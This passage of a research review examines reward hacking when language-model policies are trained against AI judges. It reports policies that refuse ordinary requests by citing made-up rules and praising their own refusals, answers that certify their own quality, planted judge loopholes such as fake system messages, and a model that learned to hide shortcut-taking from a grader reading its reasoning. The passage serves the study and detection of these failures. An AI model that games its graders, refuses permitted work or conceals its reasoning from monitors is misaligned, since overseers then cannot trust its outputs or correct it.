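After this training, the two kinds of judge looked similar on fixed answers but had very different effects on policies. Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually got the maximum score of 9 from the judge used to train them, but their scores from the reference judge rose at first and then fell sharply. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it, and neither did a penalty for drifting from the original policy.

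Policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges also got near-maximum scores from those judges, but their scores from the reference judge kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. With a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge, scores from the reference judge still declined eventually, though less severely than with a non-reasoning judge of the same size.

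Agreement in the table below is Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of how closely two graders' scores match, multiplied by 100.

| Judge | Agreement with the reference judge on fixed answers | What happened to the policies' marks from the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell sharply |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Similar reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning learned without distillation | 86.0 | Similar reward hacking |
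| 4B, distilled reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, distilled reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |

The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the reference judge less than the 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics did, yet the policies trained with it got far higher marks. Agreement on fixed answers did not predict this outcome. Those answers came from a pool of other models, so they may not have included the kinds of answers the policies later learned to produce.

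The reference judge wrote a rubric, or list of criteria, for each prompt, using the prompt and general evaluation rules but without seeing the policy's answer. The rubrics improved accuracy, raising agreement from 41.7 to 60.9 before training and from 87.8 to 89.7 after it. Even with them, the non-reasoning judge still gave high scores to bad answers.

Reasoning alone was not enough either. Some judges were trained to reason through reinforcement learning but never saw the reference judge's reasoning. One with 8 billion parameters had almost the same agreement as the 4-billion-parameter distilled judge, 86.0 against 85.9, but the policies trained with it failed in the same way as those trained with non-reasoning judges.

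The amount of reasoning the judge wrote also mattered. The standard 8-billion-parameter judge wrote about 980 tokens of reasoning per answer. A version distilled from brief reasoning wrote 43 tokens, and the policies it trained showed severe reward hacking. A version that wrote 200 tokens trained better policies, though on average they were still worse than those trained with the standard judge.

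These comparisons address a problem with *R-Align*. The non-reasoning judges had access to the same teacher's scores, so those scores alone can't explain the different curves. The difference could come from the content of the teacher's reasoning, the extra computation that long reasoning allows, or both. The failure without distillation suggests that the extra computation isn't enough, although the study doesn't report how long those judges' reasoning was.

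### What the high-scoring policy had learned

On its own, the rising curve would be strong evidence that training with better-reasoned judges produces better policies. Liu, Yu and colleagues then examined the output of one of these policies, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge.

The policy had learned to refuse ordinary requests, such as one for an essay on personal habits. It claimed that a made-up rule prohibited the task, then described its own refusal as correct. The researchers inspected 100 outputs and found the same strategy throughout.

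The reference judge gave these refusals high scores, even though its instructions already contained safeguards against manipulative answers. It still failed to detect the pattern after the researchers rewrote the instructions to target it. Other judges were also vulnerable. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 chose this policy's output over that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 per cent of the time, which put the policy above several much stronger models.

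A separate experiment used judges that compare two answers. Training with the reasoning judge again produced a policy that scored highly with the reference judge, and that policy also relied on manipulation, including exaggerated praise of its own answer.

Under the non-reasoning judges, the policies found answers that fooled the training judge but not the reference judge. Under the reasoning judge, the Llama policy found answers that fooled both, so its curves can't be read as a success. One plausible explanation is that distillation passed on the reference judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so that an answer that fooled the training judge could also fool the reference judge. The study doesn't test this, and the policy's success against GPT-4.1 suggests that more than one family of models shares the weakness.

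Some of the improvement before the sudden rise may have been real. We can't tell from the reference judge's scores, or from the close inspection, which covered a policy from late in training.

The Meta and Yale study also weakens the evidence for the *R-Align* gains, which appear only in tests that language models grade, because it makes a high mark from a model on an open-ended request weaker evidence of quality than it seemed. Nothing suggests that the *R-Align* policies learned to refuse. Their scores on mathematics and code stayed close to the starting level, which rules out wholesale refusal on such questions.

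### What "better reasons, better policy" can mean

Separate, fixed judges that give the same scores train the same policy. The claim that better reasons lead to a better policy can therefore only mean, here, that a judge that has learned to reason well gives more suitable scores to the answers the policy actually writes.

Training a judge on reasons can change its verdicts. Sun and colleagues added pairs of better and worse justifications to ordinary verdict training, and the share of RM-Bench comparisons the judge got right in both answer orders rose from 46.7 to 52.9 per cent. A judge that depends less on answer order gives a policy a more consistent signal. A policy trained only on scores is unaffected by whether the improved critiques are faithful.

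A judge that writes nothing can also produce good scores. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave a criterion and an answer to a 1.7-billion-parameter model and left its weights unchanged. They trained only a small classifier to predict from the model's internal activations whether the answer met the criterion. With this judge, a policy's score on science questions rose from 0.232 to 0.643. With an 8-billion-parameter judge that generated its verdicts as text, the same policy reached 0.594, and computing the rewards took 10.7 times as long.

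The classifier had learned from GPT-4o's labels and the larger judge had not, so this isn't a fair comparison of judges that give written reasons with judges that don't. It does show that a policy can improve a great deal when trained on scores given without written reasons.

Better critiques don't guarantee better scores. Zhang and colleagues checked whether each critique supported its own verdict. In seven of eight settings, judges that rated criteria from 0 to 10 did worse on this check than judges that marked them true or false. But training on the 0-to-10 ratings more often produced the better policy.

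The judges' accuracy may also explain the policy comparison in *EnGRICH*. The verdict-only judge averaged 67.4 per cent over seven benchmarks. The judges from the two earlier methods that brought the policy almost no benefit averaged 66.6 and 67.2 per cent, while the *EnGRICH* judge, which did improve the policy, averaged 70.3 per cent. The effect of the reasons is therefore as hard to separate from the effect of accuracy here as it is in the creative-writing gain reported by Wang, Liu and colleagues.

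The smaller pair of judges in *R-Align* therefore remains the best evidence that training on reasons can help a policy beyond what benchmark accuracy would predict. The benefit was about two points, and the open-ended half of it was graded by other language models. Fidelity and accuracy are both measured on fixed sets of answers, so neither can show when a policy starts writing answers that its judge misjudges. A stronger test would have people grade the policy's answers from several stages of training and compare their grades with each judge's scores.

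## What policies learn when they exploit a judge

A policy can exploit its judge in two ways. It might only appear to meet the judge's stated criteria, for example by announcing that a medical answer has covered every risk when it hasn't. The policy has then learned a distorted version of the judge's reasons. Or it might learn a preference that the judge's critiques never mention, such as one for a particular tone. Chance could also affect which exploit it learns, because training can reinforce only what the policy happens to write.

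Researchers find most exploits after a run has gone wrong, when these explanations are hard to tell apart. Two experiments from 2026 controlled in advance which exploits were possible.

### Which flaw a policy finds first

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) of Columbia University tried to predict before training which of a judge's flaws a policy would exploit. Each judge decided whether a policy's answer to a mathematics problem matched the correct answer. Judges like these sometimes accept answers with no mathematical content. The study covers 14 kinds of such answers, including bare punctuation, an opening phrase with no working after it, an unsupported claim to be correct, and text made to look like a system message.

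A judge can accept such answers even when instructed to reject them. Four of the seven judges had instructions to reject nonsensical answers, but one of the four, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, accepted bare punctuation on 84.7 per cent of problems.

A flaw affects training only if the policy writes the pattern and the judge accepts it. The study therefore multiplies the two rates to get a pattern's *exposure*:

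$$\text{exposure}=N\times\hat{p}\times\mathrm{FPR}$$

N is the number of answers the policy writes per training step, which was 256 (32 problems with 8 answers each), and p̂ is the share of the starting policy's answers that show the pattern. FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of problems on which the judge wrongly accepts the pattern. Multiplying the three gives the expected number of rewarded examples of the pattern per step at the start of training. The table shows two training runs, each with a different judge and two competing patterns.

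| Run | Pattern | Share of the policy's answers | Judge accepts | Exposure | Exploited first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unsupported claim to be correct | 1.40% | 90% | 3.2 | Yes |
| A | Text posing as a system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.4 | No |
| B | Bare punctuation | 2.46% | 69% | 4.3 | Yes |
| B | Opening phrase with no working | 0.66% | 86% | 1.5 | No |

For the first pattern, the calculation is 256 × 0.0140 × 0.90, or about 3.2. In run A, the policy wrote fake system messages more often, but the judge accepted them much less often. In run B, the judge was more lenient towards the opening phrase, but the policy rarely wrote it.

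The researchers had to plant these patterns because their policy, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, hardly ever wrote them on its own. Only 19 of 174,760 answers fitted any of the 14 kinds. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by examples of the patterns. In the main experiment, each pattern made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4 per cent of the training examples. They rotated these shares across three starting policies so that a pattern's frequency didn't depend on how readily the judges accepted it.

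They then ran GRPO 36 times for 300 steps, with the judge's verdict as the only reward. They counted a pattern as exploited once the share of answers that followed it and were wrong but accepted had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive checks. The policy exploited a pattern in 12 runs, and in all 12 it first exploited the one with the highest exposure. The pattern with the highest false-positive rate was first in only 6 of these runs, and the one the policy wrote most often was first in only 2. In 5 runs, the first exploited pattern was neither of these.

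Runs A and B come from another set of six runs, in which the researchers planted only two patterns that together made up 3 to 3.8 per cent of the examples. They chose each pair so that exposure pointed to one pattern and one of exposure's two factors pointed to the other. They recorded their predictions in advance, and these were right in all six runs.

Exposure has a smaller advantage in predicting whether a policy will exploit a pattern at all. Given one exploited and one unexploited pattern, exposure ranked the exploited one higher 97.4 per cent of the time, compared with 93.7 per cent for the false-positive rate alone. Auditing the judge without examining the policy is therefore still useful.

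A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to whether policies could exploit it. One judge was a fine-tuned version of another and had instructions to explain its decision step by step. It was more accurate than the original on the policy's ordinary answers, at 97.9 per cent against 93.3, but it accepted bare punctuation as an answer on 63 per cent of problems, against 13 per cent for the original. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one.

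### Why exploitation appeared only on hard problems

All 12 cases occurred on problems that the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. None occurred on problems it had solved five to seven times, although some patterns there had exposures as high as 9.4. The judges were equally strict on the hard and easy problems, accepting 14.7 per cent of the planted patterns in each group.

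The difference comes from the way GRPO compares answers within a group. If the judge accepts a fraction q of a group of eight, each accepted answer has the advantage

$$A=\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

An exploit gets an advantage of 2.47 if it is the only one of the eight answers in its group that the judge accepts, but 0.72 if it is one of five accepted. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of all answers to hard problems and almost two-thirds of answers to easy ones, so an accepted exploit had about 2.6 times as much effect on hard problems as on easy ones.

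Rejected exploits also count, because their advantage is negative. Averaged over both outcomes, the advantage of a pattern is proportional to

$$\frac{\mathrm{FPR}-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

Suppose the judge accepts 63 per cent of answers that use a certain pattern. If it accepts 20 per cent of all answers, the pattern's average advantage is about +1.0. If it accepts 65 per cent of all answers, the average advantage is slightly below zero, because ordinary attempts are accepted about as often.

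This also explains a failed prediction. In four further runs, the researchers used a rule to reject one pattern outright, as a developer might after discovering a flaw. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit instead in three of them. In the fourth, the judge accepted the predicted pattern 30 per cent of the time, but it accepted 26 per cent of all the policy's answers, so the pattern had almost no advantage. Blocking the pattern the policy had originally exploited gave little protection, delaying exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in another.

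A policy can move from one exploit to another during training. In run B, bare punctuation took hold at step 40, but the opening phrase followed at step 50 and had replaced it by the end. Once punctuation filled most of each group, the group's average acceptance approached 69 per cent, so only a pattern that the judge accepted more often could still gain. In all six runs with a later exploit, the judge accepted it more readily than the first. The policy's starting habits therefore strongly affect which flaw it finds first, but over time training favours the flaw that the judge rewards most, provided the policy still writes that pattern.

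All of this evidence comes from one small policy, 300 steps of training and mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The planted patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs, and the 12 runs with exploitation began from only three starting policies. When the researchers planted nothing, they saw no exploitation. The study is therefore strong evidence about which available flaw a policy will exploit, but only weak evidence about how often policies exploit flaws in ordinary training. Some newer judges may also have few flaws to exploit. Qwen3.8-27B accepted each pattern on at most 1.5 per cent of problems, so Lyu and colleagues didn't train a policy against it.

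### Planting a bias in a rubric judge

On open-ended tasks, exploits are harder to identify because no rule can check the answer. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied judges that score answers against a rubric. They treat the score J as a sum of three parts:

$$J=r_{\text{true}}+B+\varepsilon$$

The judge's score is the sum of the answer's true quality, the effect of the judge's biases (B) and random noise (ε). Reward hacking occurs when B rises during training while true quality stays flat or falls. Ordinary training logs contain only the total score. Real judges also have several biases at once, including preferences for long answers, sycophantic answers and answers that certify their own quality.

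To make hacking visible, the researchers planted one known bias at a time. A standard judge scored each answer against the rubric, and a second judge checked for a chosen feature, which earned the answer a bonus of 0.5. The four features were particular words, a warm tone with good wishes, a fixed three-part format, and self-praise. The standard judge's score stood in for true quality, though that judge will have its own biases.

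A 4-billion-parameter policy then trained with GRPO on either instruction-following tasks or health questions. Hacking appeared in six of the eight settings, which paired each of four biases with each task.

| Task | Planted bias | Odds ratio early in training | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | Warm tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health questions | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
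| Following instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Following instructions | Three-part format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio compares the odds of finding the feature in good and bad answers over the first 60 steps. A value of 1 means the feature had no association with quality, and 0.5 means its odds were half as high in good answers as in bad ones.

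Wang, Hao and colleagues conclude that a policy discovers a bias sooner when the rewarded feature tends to accompany real quality. Their figures support only a narrower claim, that discovery is slower when the feature tends to accompany bad answers. The features the policy discovered early had ratios close to 1, so quality gave them little help. Self-praise took longer, and it was more common in bad answers, so the standard judge's score worked against it. With only six runs, the delay could also reflect how often the policy initially wrote each feature, which is one of the two factors in exposure. The researchers suggest that rarity explains why hacking did not occur with warm tone on instruction-following tasks or the three-part format on health questions.

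Once hacking began, its speed seemed to depend on how easily the policy could produce the feature. When the researchers asked the untrained policy for each feature directly, it produced the words, tone and self-praise in at least 95 per cent of attempts each, but the format in only 66 per cent. Format hacking spread the most slowly. The share of high-scoring answers with the format took about 140 steps to rise from 20 to 30 per cent, even when the researchers changed the size of the bonus.

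### Finding the moment when hacking begins

The researchers date the start of hacking in each run to the first step where two measures both pass a threshold. One is the average gap between the total reward and the standard judge's score, and the other is the share of high-scoring answers that contain the planted feature. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the most common result. The combinations gave similar steps for most runs, but for the format bias they ranged from step 301 to 443.

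Developers can't use this method in ordinary training, because they don't know the bias in advance. The researchers built a detection agent that receives only the prompts, answers, total scores, rubrics and step numbers. It compares early and late answers, hypothesizes what changed, and searches the steps between them for the transition. Its estimates of when the transition happened were off by an average of 20 steps across the six runs. General-purpose coding agents given the same files also detected hacking in all six, but their average errors were between 33 and 70 steps.

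Simpler monitors, which read the policy's reasoning and answers at 16 fixed points, did worse and missed the hacking in all three health runs. Showing them the scores didn't help. Each answer can look fine on its own, and the change becomes clear only when a reader compares answers from different stages.

Even the best detector could misidentify the exploit. When the policy learned the warm tone, the agent placed the start of hacking within 7 steps but described the exploit as padding. All six test runs contained hacking, so they can't be used to measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

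### Answers that certify themselves

Self-praise took the longest to appear and did the most damage. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, the starting policy scored 31.7. Training without a planted bias raised this to 33.3, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 23.7. On health questions, the score rose from 42.8 to 47.4 without a planted bias and fell to 36.1 with the self-praise bonus.

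Scores from another model judge may not reflect the damage. On Arena-Hard, the instruction-following policy scored 10.5 when trained with the self-praise bonus and 8.5 when trained without it. The researchers suggest that the evaluator may favor the hacked style. The health policy scored lower with the bonus, at 8.5 compared with 10.6 without it.

The self-praising policies learned to end an answer by assessing it. Sometimes they claimed that the answer followed the instructions, and sometimes that it met the user's needs. These closing remarks sound much like a judge's critique, and they are the closest evidence so far of a policy echoing its judge.

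But the policies never received a critique. They learned this language from scores alone, because a judge with a built-in preference for self-praise gave it a bonus. So a policy can write like its judge without having learned, or even seen, the judge's reasons. In answering the ibuprofen question, for example, a policy could claim to have considered all relevant interactions without naming one.

The experiment also can't show how often policies learn this habit from ordinary judges, since the researchers planted the reward for it. But the habit does appear without a planted reward. Wang, Hao and colleagues cite earlier reports of self-praise in rubric-based training, and the Llama policy that refused ordinary requests with invented justifications also called its own refusals correct.

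To test directly whether a policy echoes its judge, researchers could use a judge whose critiques contain distinctive wording that never appears in the prompts. A policy trained only on scores can learn that wording only if using it raises its scores. Any echoing beyond that would have to come from training that gives the policy the critiques themselves.

### When a penalty reaches the model's reasoning

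Developers also use judges to discourage bad behaviour. In the Grok 4.20 model card, xAI (2026) describes using a language model to rate the severity of undesirable behaviour during training and lowering the reward when it occurs. A penalty like this may teach a policy to avoid the behaviour or only to hide it from the judge.

Google observed something close to the second outcome in a small run, not part of any production model, where it accidentally penalised a model's written reasoning for shortcut-taking. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give this as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

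During training, terms related to reward hacking became 61 per cent less frequent, while features associated with it became 26 per cent more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

The 61 per cent fall is in the use of telltale words, not in the number of shortcuts the model openly mentioned. If shortcuts increased in line with the solution features, there were 126 by the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts would then have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones fell only from about 89 to 80. On that assumption, the model's reasoning used far fewer telltale words even where it still acknowledged a shortcut.

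In a comparable run, Google hid the model's reasoning from the grader, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change in wording. It doesn't show that the penalty caused the rise in shortcuts, which might have happened anyway if shortcuts earned a higher reward.

The penalty was meant to discourage shortcuts, but the model mainly learned to avoid the language that triggered the penalty. A developer who judged the run by the model's reasoning would have thought the model had improved.

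This matters because written reasoning has been one of the better ways to catch reward hacking. In 2025, *CoT Monitoring*, a paper from OpenAI, reported that a frontier model commonly stated its plan to subvert the task in its reasoning. A monitor that read this reasoning detected hacking in coding tasks much better than one that saw only the model's actions and outputs. Google's run suggests that grading the reasoning can reduce that advantage. The problem extends beyond Google. *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, lists extensive exposure of models' reasoning to grading pressure among its topics.

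### Models that reason about their graders

Some models now reason explicitly about how someone may assess their work. OpenAI calls this *metagaming* and defines it as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario given to the model. It found that such reasoning increased across alignment tests, capability tests and games. OpenAI doesn't regard metagaming as harmful in itself, but notes that a model needs it to get around monitoring or training safeguards. It also warns that the reasoning may not stay visible in what the model writes.

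Metagaming, in which a policy infers what its grader rewards, could make exploits harder to predict. Exposure depends on how often the starting policy writes a pattern, so it predicts exploits well when the policy finds them by repeated sampling. A policy that metagames might produce an exploit absent from thousands of earlier samples. The policy in the Columbia study was too small to provide much evidence about this.

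Metagaming also makes it harder to tell whether a policy has internalised a reason. If a user asks whether vinegar is safe for a worktop, a metagaming policy might ask what the worktop is made of because it predicts that a grader will reward the question. It would then pass the same test as a policy that had internalised the reason. The two would behave differently only when the metagaming policy predicted no grader, or one with different preferences.

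## Policies trained on the words: comparisons with and without the critique's content

A policy trained on critiques may improve because of the reasons they contain. But a critique can also reveal the answer, and it usually shows whether the policy's first attempt failed, which may be enough for a successful retry. To find out which of these matters, researchers have to compare training runs that differ only in the critique's content.

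### Training on revisions and predicting critiques

Song and colleagues paired an 8-billion-parameter policy with a 235-billion-parameter judge. The judge critiques the policy's answers during training but not in the final test. One task is Knights and Knaves, a logic puzzle in which each character either always tells the truth or always lies. The policy has to work out from five characters' statements who is lying.

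Their self-distillation method trains the policy on its own revisions:

1. The policy answers the question, and the judge writes a critique of under 200 words.
2. The policy sees the question, its answer and the critique, and writes a revision.
3. The revision gets a score. Its advantage is that score minus the average score of the first attempts in the group.
4. The update changes the probability of the revision given the question alone, as if the policy had never seen a critique.

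The choice of average in step 3 matters a great deal. If a quarter of first attempts succeed, subtracting their average reward gives a correct revision an advantage of +0.75 and a wrong one −0.25. GRPO would instead compare revisions with one another, which wastes many of them. When 95 per cent of revisions are correct, about two-thirds of groups of eight contain only correct ones, and every advantage in those groups is zero, even if the policy still fails most first attempts.

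In step 4, the policy learns from revisions it wrote with the critique in view, so an unbiased update would weight each revision by the ratio of its probability without the critique to its probability with it. On AIME competition problems, those two probabilities typically differed by a factor of more than 10⁶⁰, which made the weights useless. Song and colleagues dropped the weights and accepted some bias, which makes the update close to imitation of good revisions.

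Their other method, feedback modeling, adds critique prediction to ordinary reinforcement learning. The theory behind it is that a weak policy rarely succeeds, but a judge can write a critique of every failure. If a fraction ε of attempts succeed, estimating even one component of the right update takes on the order of 1/ε attempts. The starting policy solved 0.1 per cent of Binary Matrix puzzles, which ask for the distance from each cell of a grid to the nearest zero, so it would need around 1,000 attempts.

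Rare successes may also push the policy's internal representations in only a few directions. Song and colleagues show that critique prediction moves them in the neglected directions too:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \Pi(w_T-w_0)\rVert^2=\rho^2\lambda^2\Big(T\,\mathrm{tr}(\Pi C\Pi)+T^2\,\lVert \Pi m\rVert^2\Big)$$

Here w₀ and w_T are the relevant weights before and after T steps, Π picks out the neglected directions, and ρλ is the step size. The average push from a critique is m, and C describes how pushes vary around that average. If critiques consistently push in the same direction, the T² term soon dominates.

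The formula measures how far the weights move, but the move may not be useful. The average push can be large whenever the judge's critiques differ systematically from the ones the policy would predict, and they could differ in style as easily as in insight. The analysis also assumes that the policy's answers stay as they were at the start, and Song and colleagues don't prove that reward improves, so the case for the method depends on the experiments.

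The table gives scores on first attempts, with no critique available. The last two rows are marks out of 10 from a language model, and the rest are accuracies.

| Task | Starting policy | Scores alone | Critiques in context | Training on revisions | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 0.058 | 0.373 | 0.352 | 0.802 | 0.880 |
| Shortest Path | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.384 | 0.830 | 0.905 |
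| Binary Matrix | 0.001 | 0.125 | 0.950 | 0.976 | 0.978 |
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 0.376 | 0.558 | 0.578 | 0.598 | 0.636 |
| Stories (LitBench) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| Varied writing (WritingBench) | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

In the "critiques in context" runs, GRPO trained the policy to answer twice, the second time with a critique in its context. On Knights and Knaves, this policy solved 63.6 per cent of puzzles on its second attempt but only 35.2 per cent on its first, slightly fewer than the policy trained on scores alone. It had learned to use critiques but not to do as well without them. On Binary Matrix, by contrast, training with critiques in context was enough to bring first-attempt accuracy to 95 per cent.

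The gains on mathematics were much smaller than on the puzzles, where the test came from the same generator as the training set. The writing scores warrant more caution because Feedback Descent, which rewrites the prompt without changing the policy's weights, reached 8.25 on LitBench, well above the 6.83 from training on scores. On WritingBench it scored 5.30, below the starting policy. So story scores can rise a lot without much new skill, and the rise may not carry over to other kinds of writing.

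### One sentence in place of the critique

Song and colleagues then replaced each critique with a single sentence telling the policy whether its previous answer was correct. On Knights and Knaves and on MATH500, training on revisions worked clearly better with full critiques than with these sentences, so the gain can't come entirely from having a second attempt and knowing that the first one failed.

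*PI Distillation* (2026), a write-up of an informal three-day research sprint, reached the opposite conclusion, that the content of any hints given to the model made no difference. Telling a model that it had failed, letting it retry, and training it on the correct retries raised accuracy by 8 to 12 points on mathematics and 23 on code. This is much weaker evidence than Song and colleagues' controlled comparison, but both could be right about their own tasks, since a model that can find its mistake once it knows there is one has little use for an explanation.

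The one-sentence control removes both the critique's reasons and any answers it contains, so it can't separate their effects. The judge is told to give "concrete, actionable hints" and is not told to withhold the answer. Two of the three critiques printed in the paper state the answer. One lists every cell on a valid route through a grid after the policy wrongly concluded that no route existed. The other gives the correct total after the policy made an addition error.

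The third critique, of a Knights and Knaves answer, contains only reasons. It points out that the policy assumed one character was honest without proof, and it suggests testing assumptions for contradictions. The revision avoids that mistake and mentions a process of elimination, but it gives the right answer without carrying one out. Training on that revision would reward a correct answer without the working to support it.

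The 200 test puzzles weren't in the training set, so memorised answers can't explain the results. But a policy could learn to find routes by using the judge's answers as worked examples, without learning anything from the judge's reasons. Similarly, if critiques often contain the answer, learning to predict them is partly practice at solving the problem. Song and colleagues didn't include a run in which the judge gives the answer without an explanation, which would separate the effect of the answers from that of the explanations.

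### Whether the extra text acts on the mistake

Self-distillation methods such as SDPO instead use the critique to give each token its own credit or blame. Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026) tested in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* whether that credit falls where the reasoning goes wrong.

They took wrong answers from three models and ran each model over its own answers again, this time as a teacher with either a correct solution or a critique in context. They measured how strongly the extra text changed the teacher's probabilities at each position, and how it changed the log-probability of the token the policy had written, which equals SDPO's advantage. A negative advantage at a mistake is corrective, because training would make the mistaken token less likely.

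Any critique in context may change a model's probabilities, regardless of its content. The researchers therefore repeated each measurement with a *placebo critique*, written about an answer to a different problem, and subtracted the result. If the real critique lowers a token's log-probability by 1.5 and the placebo lowers it by 0.4, the critique's content accounts for a change of −1.1. For the correct solution, the placebo was a solution of similar length to a different problem.

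A language model flagged wrong sentences, and both GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 had to agree with each flag. For the Olmo models, Claude Sonnet 5 had also done the flagging, so only GPT-5.2 was an independent check. The researchers then compared the 20 tokens after the first wrong sentence with similar stretches after sound sentences in the same answer. The table shows the difference in standard deviations, adjusted so that a signal unrelated to errors would average zero. A useful signal is positive for reaction and negative for correction.

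| Model | Extra text | Puzzles: reaction | Puzzles: correction | Hard mathematics: reaction | Hard mathematics: correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Correct solution | −0.17 | +0.11 | +0.07 | +0.17 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Critique by GPT-5.2 | +0.75 | −0.62 | +0.78 | −0.54 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Its own critique | +0.16 | −0.07 | +0.18 | −0.07 |
| Olmo-3-32B | Correct solution | +0.09 | −0.41 | +0.15 | −0.06 |
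| Olmo-3-32B | Critique by GPT-5.2 | +0.76 | −0.43 | +1.20 | −0.62 |
| Olmo-3-32B | Its own critique | +0.47 | −0.01 | +0.40 | −0.42 |

With a correct solution in context, the teachers mostly reacted no more strongly to mistakes than to the rest of the text. With GPT-5.2's critique in context, they reacted to mistakes strongly and in the right direction. The critic had seen the same solution as the teachers, so Maniparambil and colleagues argue that the critique helps because the critic has already done the work of finding the mistake. A model has to compare a text with the solution to write a critique, but not to rescore the text.

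GPT-5.2 is also a far more capable model than the teachers, so each model's own critique is the fairer test of this argument. Those results agree with the GPT-5.2 results but are weaker and less consistent. Qwen3-1.7B's critiques quoted a passage within five sentences of a real mistake for only about a fifth of the wrong answers, compared with 57 to 67 per cent for GPT-5.2. On the puzzles, Olmo-3-32B's own critique located mistakes but didn't correct them. The correct solution did lower the probability of the mistaken tokens on the puzzles, almost as much as GPT-5.2's critique did, though this comparison used only 114 problems.

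Each critique pairs a short quotation from the answer with an explanation of what is wrong. When the researchers removed the explanation, the teacher still reacted at the right place, but the correction shrank, and with a larger teacher it could vanish or reverse. When they removed the quotation, the teacher reacted less strongly at the mistake. The quotation therefore mainly locates the mistake, while the explanation provides the correction. In the ibuprofen example, quoting the sentence that calls the combination fine would direct the teacher to it, and the remark about blood pressure medicines would lower the probability the teacher assigns to that sentence.

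The critique also changed what the teacher would have written. After a mistake in a puzzle, the teacher's preferred token was a word such as "Wait" or "But" in 23.9 per cent of the positions examined, compared with 7.7 per cent after sound sentences. With the correct solution in context, both figures were 4.9 per cent. This training would therefore reinforce, in part, a habit of reconsidering at the point where the reasoning fails. The policy can benefit later only if it recognises such points without a critique.

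### Small training runs

This study's training evidence is thin. Maniparambil and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B-Instruct for 100 steps on 320 Knights and Knaves puzzles with four to eight characters, then tested it on 300 puzzles with nine to eleven. The critique-based runs added a correction only to the sentence the critique quoted and the next 50 tokens. The comparison method, RLCSD, is a form of self-distillation, and in these runs the teacher had a correct derivation in its context.

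| Training | Accuracy on larger puzzles |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 50.9% |
| GRPO with critiques by GPT-5 mini | 56.4% |
| RLCSD | 56.7% |
| RLCSD with critiques by GPT-5 mini | 60.6% |
| RLCSD with the policy's own critiques | 59.3% |

Critiques helped in both settings, and the policy's own were nearly as good as GPT-5 mini's. But if the policy tried each test puzzle once, each score has a margin of error of nearly 6 points, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

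The RLCSD result also complicates the study's main argument. A teacher with a correct solution in context gave almost no useful signal at mistakes, yet training with that teacher raised accuracy by about as much as adding critiques did. Some of the benefit of self-distillation must therefore come from something other than the signal at mistakes.

Every critic in the study had the correct solution in front of it, including the policy when it criticised its own answers. The results therefore concern critiques as a way to deliver a known solution, which a judge of medical advice or essays usually doesn't have. The placebo comparison showed that a critique's content changes the teacher's probabilities. It did not show that the content caused the policy's improvement, because the study included no training run with placebo critiques.

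In a pilot on four harder puzzles that the model had never solved in 64 attempts, it solved one with GRPO, apparently by luck, and two of the other three with critique-based training. Each method was run only once, so the pilot shows little more than that critiques can provide a signal when every attempt fails.

### Placebos and partial information in training

One study did train with placebos, but they replaced correct solutions instead of critiques. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) replaced the solution in the teacher's context with an unrelated problem and its solution. It found that the gains from self-distillation came mainly from how the added context changed the teacher's general behaviour, and much less from access to the correct solution. This fits the weak signals that Maniparambil and colleagues measured. If a teacher barely uses the solution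 where the policy goes wrong, replacing it with another problem's solution should reduce the gains only slightly.

A teacher can differ from its policy even when it sees no added text. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) uses a control in which the teacher gets no solution but reasons at length, while the policy answers directly. Any gain in that run comes from the difference in mode. Without such a control, researchers could mistake that gain for an effect of the solution.

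The reasoning within a solution may add little too. *Preference-Based Self-Distillation* (2026) gave the teacher either the final answer with its full reasoning or the final answer alone. The policies scored 77.3, 69.0 and 45.6 on three mathematics competitions when the teacher had the reasoning, and 76.8, 68.6 and 45.3 when it had only the answer. If the answer alone works nearly as well, the success of a critique that includes the answer is poor evidence that its reasons mattered.

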